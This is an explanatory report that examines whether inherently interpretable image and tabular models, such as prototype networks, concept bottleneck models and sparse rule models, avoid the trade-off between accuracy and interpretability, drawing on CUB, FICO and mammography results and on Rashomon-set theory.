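# Whether inherently interpretable deep learning models avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

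## What the three kinds of model do, and what a joint gain claims

Inherently interpretable deep learning models are neural networks designed so that their own computation explains their predictions. To learn why such a network called a bird a woodpecker, a person can inspect the parts of the network that produced the prediction, without a second program to explain it. These designs have a reputation for being less accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that early models of this sort, which predicted named attributes before predicting a class, performed worse than ordinary neural networks, and that this gave rise to the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Researchers claim that many newer designs improve both at once. Whether they do depends a good deal on which model they are compared with and how interpretability is measured.

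### Classifiers, backbones and black boxes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, here a list of bird species. It computes a score for every label and picks the highest. The classifier is a neural network that learns how to score from thousands of labelled photographs rather than from handwritten rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the correct labels tend to score highest. Accuracy is the share of pictures not used in training that the classifier labels correctly.

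Most tasks have too few images to train a large network from scratch, so researchers start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large, general collection of photographs such as ImageNet. The backbone turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise shapes, colours and textures. In the bird classifiers of *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), a photograph 224 pixels square becomes a 7-by-7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. An ordinary classifier feeds its features straight into a final layer that produces a score for each species. The numbers have no labels, so reading them would not explain why the answer was "woodpecker". Researchers call such a model a black box, which the survey *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues) defines as a model that hides its internal behaviour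 and gives out only its prediction.

One response, called post-hoc explanation, is to leave the black box as it is and explain it afterwards. A saliency map, for example, colours the pixels that seem to have mattered most for a prediction. The explanation comes from a separate procedure, so it can be wrong about the model, and Chen and colleagues object that such methods do not show how the network reaches its decisions. It can also fail to find what the person is looking for. When Koh and colleagues used a simple linear model to predict bird attributes from the features of a trained black box, they got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for networks they had trained to predict the attributes.

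The other response is to build the model for inspection from the start. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write that a black box *f* needs a separate explanation method *e*, whereas in a self-explaining model *e* = *f*. This equation describes a goal, and how far a given model meets it has to be tested. Some models that pass as interpretable do not aim for it. Di Marino and colleagues call interpretability strong when the inspectable part helps to produce every output, and weak when that part only influences training and is not used to compute outputs afterwards. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, points out that even in the strong case someone still has to put the result into a form that its reader understands. An explanation can also be untrue to the model even if the inspectable part helps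 to produce the output and the result is presented in an understandable form.

### One woodpecker, three designs

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker to show how their model, ProtoPNet, works. The same photograph can also illustrate the other two designs.

ProtoPNet is a prototype network that stores ten learned prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the feature vector of one patch in a training photograph, so a person can look at the patch. Given the woodpecker, the network compares each prototype with every position in the image and keeps the best match. The bird's head matches a stored red-bellied woodpecker head with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network adds up the weighted scores for each species, and the red-bellied woodpecker gets the highest total. The explanation has the form "this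 looks like that". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird identified as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of known clay-colored sparrows. The network learns which patches to store from the species label of each photograph, without labels for parts such as the head.

Given the same woodpecker, a concept bottleneck model first scores a fixed list of attributes with human names, such as crown colour or wing pattern, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes for birds and a single linear layer from attributes to species. The advantage is that a person can correct a score and have the model predict again, which the literature calls an intervention. A birdwatcher could do this if shade had misled the model about the crown. Koh and colleagues also describe a radiologist who sees that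 a supposed bone spur on an x-ray is an artefact and could correct it to see how the predicted arthritis grade changes. The drawback is that the training images need attribute labels as well as class labels.

Attention-based classifiers compute weights over the regions of an image and rely more on regions with higher weights. The explanation is these weights laid over the image. In the coarser versions that Chen and colleagues describe, the highlighted area would cover roughly the whole woodpecker, while finer versions highlight parts such as the head and the wing. Both show which regions the model relied on, but not how it used what was in them. Chen and colleagues add that some of these models use another network to select the regions, and that its selection is unexplained. They were arguing for their own design, but the point is fair.

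### The bird photographs behind most of the numbers

Nearly all of this work reports results on one dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, with around 60 for most species (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, filtered and annotated the photographs. Each photograph has a box around the bird and positions for 15 body parts, which later papers call keypoints. Each position is the median of five workers' clicks. Each photograph also has yes-or-no answers for 312 visual attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 attributes.

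The test is hard because some sparrow species look almost the same even to expert birdwatchers, while two photographs of one species can differ greatly in pose and light. The best automatic method that Wah and colleagues tried on full photographs identified 10.3% of the birds correctly. The black box that Koh and colleagues trained nine years later reached 82.5%.

Builders of interpretable models settled on CUB because of its annotations. The attributes serve as ready-made concepts, and the keypoints let researchers check whether a "wing" explanation falls on the wing. Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and replaced the per-image answers with a majority vote within each species, so that if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. Most later concept models used these labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing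 Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the labels contradict the original per-image answers in nearly one case in five.

Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test photographs. The overlap probably inflates the accuracy of a black box and an interpretable model about equally when both use the same backbone, but it is a bigger concern when their backbones differ.

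### Interpretability has no unit

Accuracy is the percentage of answers a model gets right, and two laboratories that test the same model on the same pictures will get the same figure. Interpretability has no comparable measure, and Di Marino and colleagues note that the literature contains no official definition of it. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 606 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining models. One in three of those 312 gave only anecdotal evidence, usually a few convincing-looking examples, and one in five included a test with users. Nauta and colleagues also divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, but found no standard way to score them.

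Papers therefore always report a stand-in for interpretability. The easiest to compute is size, which is also easy to compare. A short explanation is easier to take in than a long one, so researchers count prototypes, concepts or non-zero weights, and call a model with few of them sparse. A ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of 200 species starts with 2,000 prototypes, and training pushes the weights that connect each prototype to other species towards zero. Size doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct, so a model that always displayed the same single patch would score very well on size.

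Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the prediction depends on. The usual test is to change something the explanation cites and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If an explanation cites a woodpecker's head, for example, covering the head should change the model's scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalizes this test by requiring that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the model's output after an intervention, Δ̂ is the change predicted beforehand from the explanation alone, and ξ is a stated tolerance. It also requires that the variables in the explanation belong to the computation that produced the output, and that training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. A network that has never seen a bird with a grey square over its head may react to the square rather than to the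 missing head.

Another candidate measure is agreement with human labels. For a concept model, this is concept accuracy, the share of attributes that the model gets right. For a prototype or attention model, it may be how often the highlighted region contains the right keypoint. But an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model, and the reverse. If a model has learned a mistaken rule from bad data, a faithful explanation will look wrong to people and score poorly on this measure. Nauta and colleagues report the opposite case, which is worse: saliency maps looked sensible to observers even though they closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

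The remaining option is to have people use the explanations to predict the model's output, notice its errors, or make more accurate decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) proposes three such measures for prototype models and reports trying them on Mechanical Turk workers. Studies like this come closest to testing what interpretability is supposed to be for, but they are slow and expensive, and their results rarely replicate. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues also argue that these studies favour simple explanations that fit people's expectations over ones that fit the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose classification of such tests the review summarises, hold that computed scores work best once user studies have confirmed that a class of models is interpretable, but most papers skip those studies.

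Authors can also invent their own measures. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, introduced a new kind of prototype model together with two new scores for judging such models, Distinctiveness and Comprehensiveness. Proposing new scores is reasonable, since Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, had complained that nobody had a full overview of how to evaluate prototype models. But a win on a score designed alongside the model is weaker evidence than a win on a score the model's authors did not choose.

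### An attempt at a definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, think that the lack of an agreed definition makes the whole field ill-posed, and they offer one. Take a model *m*, a user whose reasoning is a function *h*, and a translation *τ* from the model's symbols into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

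*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)).

Running the model and translating its answer should give the same result as translating the input and letting the user reason from it. The paper calls this inference equivariance. In the woodpecker example, the model goes from its numbers to a species and someone reads off the name, while the birdwatcher goes directly from "red crown, barred wing" to a name. The two names should match for this bird and for every other.

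Several things follow. Interpretability is relative to a user, so a model may be interpretable to an ornithologist and opaque to everyone else. It comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and part ways on others. And nobody can check it by brute force. An image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰. (The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is out by some fifty orders of magnitude, though the check is hopeless all the same.)

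Barbiero and colleagues therefore compare the model and the user on concepts instead of pixels. If a small set of concepts keeps all the information in the image that matters for the task, and if the translation attaches each concept to the same objects for the model and the user, then it is enough to compare the two on combinations of concepts. This leaves fewer cases to compare, but there may still be too many. The 112 yes-or-no attributes in the usual CUB set-up give 2¹¹² combinations, more than for the toy image, so Barbiero and colleagues also call for models that break the decision into small steps with few inputs each.

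Agreement between the two routes does not ensure that a concept's name matches its meaning. The paper gives an example in which a model has swapped the labels for "zero" and "one" but still reaches the right answer about even numbers, and concludes that a separate procedure must align the names. It is also not entirely clear what *h* should be when the model knows more than the user. If *h* is the user's own opinion about the bird, a model that beats the user fails the test in exactly the cases where it is better. This problem does not arise if *h* is the user's prediction of what the model will say, an older idea that the definition is meant to cover. The paper describes its definition as "not universal". *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a year later and shares several authors, derives interpretability from different premises and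 still calls its formal conditions an open question.

### Three claims behind "improves both"

A joint gain is an improvement in both accuracy and measured interpretability over a stated comparison model. "Improves both" can mean at least three things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

The modest claim is that a new interpretable model is both more accurate and more interpretable than an earlier one. Chen and colleagues make this claim when they compare ProtoPNet with a predecessor that compared whole images and needed an extra network to draw its prototypes. They write that dropping the extra network improved both explanations and accuracy. Claims like this are common and often true, but they are weak evidence against the trade-off, since the earlier model may just have been a poor one.

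A stronger claim is that the interpretable model matches a black box, but papers also use "comparable" for models that do somewhat worse. Chen and colleagues use it for results up to 3.5 percentage points below the black box, and Koh and colleagues for an error of 19.9% on CUB where the black box had 17.5%. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of black box. A matched baseline has the same backbone, pretraining, data, input cropping and tuning effort as the interpretable model, and without one the measured gap can vary widely. Cropping alone can change accuracy by several points. Chen and colleagues list one attention model at 70.5% on photographs cropped to the bird and 63.0% on full ones.

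Barbiero and colleagues make the strongest claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, where they call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". If they are right, designers can keep making a model more interpretable without losing accuracy.

The first claim can be true when the other two are false, as an invented example shows. The interpretability test in the example could be any of the measures above.

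| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy | Explanations that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 88% | none offered |
| Older interpretable model | 80% | 50% |
| Newer interpretable model | 84% | 60% |
| Newer model, tightened further | 79% | 80% |

The newer model beats the older one by 4 points of accuracy and 10 points on the test, so the claim of a joint gain is true. It is still 4 points less accurate than the black box. Training it harder to produce explanations that pass the test raises the pass rate by 20 points but lowers accuracy by 5, which leaves it 1 point less accurate than the older model.

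The trade-off can be drawn as a frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor interpretability can rise without a fall in the other. Among these four, the older model lies inside the frontier because the newer one is better in both respects. The black box, the newer model and its tightened version all lie on it, so moving from one to another means losing either accuracy or interpretability. Progress has moved the frontier outwards but has not removed the trade-off. The strongest claim would require a model with 88% accuracy whose explanations pass at least 80% of the time, and evidence that tightening it further does not reduce its accuracy. A different test of the explanations might also rank the four models differently, and without an agreed common unit, we can't tell whether gaining 20 points on the test is worth losing 5 points of accuracy.

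Few papers trace a frontier for their own model, but Koh and colleagues did so by varying *λ*, the weight that training gives to predicting the concepts correctly relative to the task. At *λ* = 0, the concepts have no effect on training and the model is an ordinary black box. They plotted task error against concept error for each setting. On knee x-rays, reducing one error hardly increased the other. On CUB, they report "some trade-off" in the plot's caption, with the lowest species error in black boxes and models with a small *λ*, although they write in the main text that they observed none overall.

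## The view that the trade-off can be avoided

The fullest case against the trade-off comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. One interpretable model that matches the best black box on some problem is enough to show that the conflict is not necessary, and Rudin does not claim that every problem has such a model.

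Rudin objects partly to how people came to believe in the trade-off. In its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, printed a chart that showed learning methods losing interpretability as they gained accuracy. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data. Its axes had no units, and it is unclear which algorithms would produce such a curve. She adds that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair. The chart also assumed a fixed dataset, whereas analysts usually look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data and try again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, and her team gained more from correcting the data after reading the models. These are good reasons to ignore the chart, but a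 trade-off could still exist.

### How far the claim goes

Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables in which each column, such as age or number of past arrests, is informative on its own. On such data, she finds that neural networks and other complex models often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS learned three rules from data for Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that these rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS is a weak benchmark,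 since she says experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine learning algorithm. But she also cites studies in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning methods.

She is more careful about images. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy there and that interpretability is much harder to define for images than for tabular data. She claims only that designers can build "some forms of interpretability" into vision models without losing accuracy, and offers ProtoPNet as her example. She also allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, although she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) want interpretable models to be the default for many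 high-stakes decisions, with exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, for tasks where nobody needs a reason for the decision, and for cases with "no practical way to create an interpretable model". The last exception is large because it covers the cases in which the trade-off would be real.

Much also depends on what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin wrote with five colleagues, concedes that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. It denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which it defines as obeying constraints that vary by domain. This position is consistent but hard to test, because if a tight constraint reduces accuracy, a designer can choose a looser one and still call the result interpretable.

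Rudin's own training objective for rule lists and trees even contains a trade-off. The algorithm looks for the model *f* that minimises

error(*f*) + *λ* × size(*f*),

so at *λ* = 0.01 it accepts up to one percentage point more training error for each rule it can drop. Rudin and colleagues reply that a trade-off in the objective need not appear in the models. If many models have nearly the same error, the size term only picks the smallest of them and costs almost nothing.

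### The evidence from credit scoring

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, ran a competition in which entrants had to train a black box to predict who would default on a loan and then explain it. A team that included Rudin built an interpretable model instead, and Rudin reports that the team won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize.

Rudin and colleagues later compared seven kinds of model on the same data, and the table below shows five of them. The interpretable model groups the 23 features into categories such as past delinquencies, scores each category, and combines the scores. Boosted trees and random forests are black boxes that combine many decision trees. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

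| Model on the FICO data | Accuracy over 10 test folds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 |

The interpretable model scores highest, but its lead of 1.6 points over the neural network is smaller than the spread between folds, so the result is better read as a tie. Two much smaller models also came close: a single decision tree with seven leaves, at about 72%, and an additive model that used 11 of the features, at 72.3%. The FICO data are split roughly evenly between people who defaulted and people who did not, and a coin toss would score about 50%. Every model in the table still gets more than a quarter of the cases wrong.

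A weakness of the comparison is that people who favour interpretable models ran it. Rudin herself warns that machine learning's publication culture encourages authors to tune their own method carefully and its competitors poorly, which exaggerates the differences between algorithms. Her warning is about black boxes, but it applies equally to papers that introduce interpretable models. This bias probably matters little here, since logistic regression, a standard method that nobody was promoting, did as well as the rest.

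Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells an older case from the published replies to a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman, who held that the most accurate models have to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), found that all his models with between 27 and 36 customer characteristics did equally well on the test sample. He then tried to capture interactions between characteristics by adjusting the score for overlapping groups of customers, but nothing he tried beat a single scorecard for everyone. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had trained on the same data.

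Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. The passages she quotes contain no accuracy figures, and a neural network from before 2001 is weak evidence about current ones. The FICO comparison is better evidence for the same conclusion.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin also has a theoretical argument for why accurate interpretable models should be common. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many datasets allow many different models that are about equally accurate. The Rashomon set is the set of all models *f* in a class for which

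*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*,

where *L* is the loss, such as the share of wrong predictions, *f*\* is the best model in the class, and *ε* is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If *f*\* is wrong 27% of the time and *ε* is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time. Dividing the size of this set by the size of the whole class gives the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in the class that are good.

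The argument is that noisy problems have large Rashomon sets, and that large Rashomon sets are likely to contain simple models. If so, a noisy problem probably has a simple model about as accurate as the best complex one, even if nobody has found it yet. Finding it can be computationally hard, which Rudin gives as one reason people rarely look.

### Does noise make the set large?

A problem is noisy in this sense when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two people with the same credit history may differ in whether they repay a loan. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in four steps that such noise leads to simpler models and larger Rashomon ratios.

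They begin with a theorem that flipping each yes-or-no label at random, with a probability below one half, increases the variance of a model's loss. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of cases and 20% of the labels then flip, it becomes wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. The variance of an error that occurs with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

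Higher variance should make performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. This step is supported by a mathematical upper bound on the gap between training and test error, and the bound grows with the variance. The experiments matter more, because the bound can rise while the gap stays the same. On four real datasets, the gap for decision trees of a fixed depth widened as Semenova and colleagues added noise.

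The next step in the argument is that an analyst who notices a model doing much worse on new data will switch to a simpler kind of model. The researchers simulated this by letting cross-validation choose the depth of a tree, and it chose shallower trees as the noise increased. Rudin and colleagues remark that the argument could stop here, since the analyst already has a simpler model that does better on new data than the complex one did.

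The remaining step is to show that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. A proof for decision trees relies on two assumptions. Every leaf of every good tree must classify clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and the data must contain enough features so uninformative that no tree using only them would be good. Semenova and colleagues say that both assumptions usually hold. They also measured the ratio for trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

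They prove a direct link between noise and the Rashomon ratio only for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and that proof concerns noise in the inputs, not the labels. They write that elsewhere the link is "mostly supported by experiments". The premise about noise is therefore a generalisation from experiments on trees and linear models, with proofs for some special cases.

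### Does a large set contain a simple model?

The second premise relies more on theorems. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) examine when a simpler class of models within a complex class must contain a good model.

They first treat the simpler class as a random draw from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random draw of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, the draw has to be about ten times larger. They admit that the example is artificial, because nobody picks simple models at random.

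A more realistic theorem replaces the random draw with an assumption about distance. It assumes that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance *δ* of it, where two models are close if they give similar outputs. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several non-overlapping balls of radius *δ*. Each ball contains a simple model, because the model at its centre is in the Rashomon set. These simple models are all different because the balls do not overlap, and they are all accurate because the balls lie inside the Rashomon set. There are therefore at least as many simple, accurate models as there are non-overlapping balls in the set.

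This argument is sound but conditional. Semenova and colleagues say that most of the conditions are not simple to verify in practice. The distance assumption is plausible for decision trees, since shallow trees can approximate deeper ones fairly well. The size of the Rashomon set is harder to establish, because computing it directly takes a lot of computation or is impossible for most kinds of model. They suggest treating similar performance by many different algorithms on the data as an indirect sign that the set is large.

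The FICO results show that sign, but using it there is slightly circular because logistic regression was one of the algorithms that performed equally well. An analyst who saw the sign already had a simple and accurate model. The theory is more useful for explaining why such ties are common than as separate evidence that they occur. It would add new information where several complex algorithms perform equally well and nobody has yet tried a simple one.

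### From tables to images

Most of the argument above does not apply to the models in the rest of this report, which classify images. Rudin writes in her 2025 paper that computer vision is not a noisy problem, because an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. She says that enormously complex neural networks dominate vision and language but have made no progress on noisy problems, and that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent where there is no noise. Her position is narrower than a general denial of the trade-off. It implies that the label-noise argument gives little reason to expect models that are both simple and accurate for a benchmark like CUB, where each photograph shows one species and the difficulty is identifying it.

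Rudin and colleagues go further and say that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. Recognising a bird from its pixels looks much like that. They add that a problem without noise can still have a large set if its classes lie far apart. This is why almost any method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Class separation is unlikely to help much with CUB, where the sparrows are nearly identical.

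Deep networks may still have large Rashomon sets. Rudin and colleagues cite work by D'Amour and others on medical images of eyes and skin, which found that changing only the random seed for training could dramatically alter the final model's behaviour. If many different networks are equally good, the ball argument could in principle start from that fact, and the definition of a Rashomon set explicitly allows neural networks as the model class. But someone would then have to show that a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model lies near every good black-box network. The two papers by Semenova and colleagues cover trees, linear models and polynomials, and Rudin does not claim a proof for deep networks.

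The theorems also measure the simplicity of a class by how many different functions it can represent, which is different from interpretability. ProtoPNet keeps the whole backbone of a black box and adds a layer on top, so it is hardly simple in that sense, but people call it interpretable because of the form of its last steps. Even if a theorem guaranteed a smaller network, a person might not be able to understand that network.

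For images, the case rests on examples. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* claims that a "plethora" of computer vision techniques gain interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, and cites ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models among them. But in the papers that introduced them, both models were slightly less accurate on CUB than the black-box models they were compared with.

### AsymMirai

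Predicting disease from scans combines raw images with noisy outcomes, since a mammogram taken today cannot show for certain whether a woman will have cancer in five years. Rudin's argument should therefore hold better here than for bird photographs. Mirai, a black-box deep learning model, predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms and outperforms standard clinical risk models. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), including Rudin, set out to learn whether Mirai's predictions depend on differences between the left and right breast, and to build a simpler model that uses only those differences.

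AsymMirai keeps the part of Mirai that turns mammograms into features and replaces the rest. According to *Mammo-FM* (2025), which describes a later system that borrows the design, such a model compares the features of the two breasts place by place for each standard camera angle and maps where they differ. It then scores the differences and averages the scores from the two angles into a single risk score. A radiologist can see from the map which tissue raised the score, but the features themselves are as hard to interpret as they are in Mirai.

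The researchers compared the two models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, according to Health Tech World's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*. *AsymMirai* reports these results:

| Prediction | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) | P value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 | below 0.001 |

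The abstract calls this "similar performance", and Donnelly referred to "surprisingly high accuracy" in a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes the journal. Both descriptions are generous. The differences are statistically significant, and since an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the advantage over guessing at five years is 0.21 for Mirai but 0.16 for the interpretable model, almost a quarter less. The two models' risk scores also correlate at only about 0.7, so each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. It is still impressive that an interpretable model comes fairly close to a black box with a single comparison between left and right, but the model is measurably less accurate.

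Rudin and colleagues do expect a trade-off when a simple model has to approximate a complex one that someone has already chosen, because the complex model's outputs contain no noise. This does not explain AsymMirai's result, because the original version was trained on actual cancer diagnoses, as *Mammo-FM* notes, and not to imitate Mirai. A better defense of Rudin's view is that she claims only that an accurate interpretable model exists. AsymMirai was a test of one idea about what matters in a mammogram, and an interpretable model based on another might be more accurate. That is quite possible, but it also means that no single disappointing result can be strong evidence against her claim.

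*AsymMirai* also reports an encouraging three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients in whom the model highlighted the same tissue repeatedly over time. If this holds up, the explanation would help doctors recognise which predictions to trust, which they cannot tell from an overall AUC. However, the group is small and was selected based on the model's own behaviour, and the abstract gives no figure for Mirai on the same women.

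*Mammo-FM* changed the training so that its interpretable risk model learns partly from cancer diagnoses and partly from Mirai's predictions, with a weight *α* that sets the balance. The design remains as interpretable as before, but this training requires a black-box model to learn from.

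## The views that interpretability has a price, always or sometimes

Leo Breiman's Rashomon effect supports Rudin's case, but he believed in the trade-off. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". Later writers have made the claim more precise, and several of them conclude that how much accuracy interpretable models lose depends on the data, the choice of concepts or the time available.

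### Breiman's trees and forests

Breiman graded two methods he had helped to invent. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once used a tree to show a group of Colorado judges what delayed criminal cases, and one of its branches singled out a District N. Afterward, Breiman heard one judge say that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. A random forest builds 50 or 100 trees, each partly at random, and lets them vote. Breiman gave it an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees.

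He compared the two on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them. Six of the ten are below.

| Dataset | Single tree, test error | Random forest, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The gap is about one point for diabetes and eleven for handwritten digits. This fits Rudin's distinction between noisy and noiseless problems fairly well, since eight measurements cannot determine whether someone has diabetes, while an image of a digit is enough to identify it. The glass data fit less well, because the forest is eight points more accurate but still misclassifies 22% of cases. Those errors may come from a shortage of data rather than noise, though, since there are only 214 samples.

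In a direct reply to Breiman, Rudin points out that his trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so his table compares forests with CART's trees and not with the best small tree. She also thinks his other example of a simple model, linear regression, is too simple. A linear model can only represent the risk of reoffending as changing at a constant rate with age, when it actually falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve to each variable, can follow that shape and still fit on a sheet of paper. Her reply works for tables of medical or criminal records, but she does not produce a small tree that reads digits from 256 pixels, and her argument about noise gives no reason to expect one.

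Breiman himself thought it was wrong to frame the issue as a choice between accuracy and interpretability, because statisticians want reliable information. His example was a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered it to 17.4% and a random forest to 12.3%. Judging by the regression coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the most important, but 12 and 17 ranked highest in the forest, which had an error of 14.3% with either of these alone. The logistic regression was therefore easy to interpret, but its ranking of the variables was probably wrong. The forest misclassified only about eight fewer patients, but any interpretable model that predicts poorly could mislead in the same way.

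### What a list of concepts leaves out

The accuracy that concept bottleneck models lose by being interpretable can be calculated. They predict the class from the concepts alone, so they lose any information that the concepts omit.

Suppose that four species, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and that A and B have the same value for every concept on the list. Given the true concepts of a bird, a rule can always recognise C and D. When it sees the combination that A and B share, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is

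Σ *P*(*c*) × max *P*(*y* | *c*),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts *c*, and the maximum picks the most likely species *y* for each combination. Here this comes to ½ × ½ + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 75%. More photographs or a deeper network between concepts and species would not help. A black box could still reach 100% if the photographs show some difference between A and B that is not on the list, such as the length of the bill.

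Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, regard a gap in accuracy as inevitable in practice because it is often infeasible to list every concept that a task needs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) agrees that real concepts usually do not fully determine the class. *Concept frustration* (2026) gives an exact formula for the accuracy ceiling in an artificial linear model with normally distributed variables. In this model, missing concepts reduce accuracy less when they correlate with the listed ones. For example, if long-billed birds also tend to be large, including size in the list recovers some of the accuracy lost by omitting the bill.

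The bound is correct, but it applies only to the true concepts. A trained model passes on scores, such as 0.83 for "red crown", and these can carry information about the species beyond what the concept's name describes. The literature calls this leakage. It can raise a model's accuracy above 75%, while errors in predicting the concepts can leave it well below.

The bound also may not limit accuracy on CUB. The usual labels come from a majority vote, so all birds of a species have the same 112 attribute labels. In principle, eight yes-or-no attributes would be enough to distinguish the 200 species, since 2⁸ = 256. If no two species share all 112 labels, the true labels identify the species perfectly and the ceiling is 100%. The deficit that Koh and colleagues measured against their black box must then come from errors in predicting the attributes, from the way they trained the model, or from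 the single linear layer that turns attributes into species, rather than from missing concepts.

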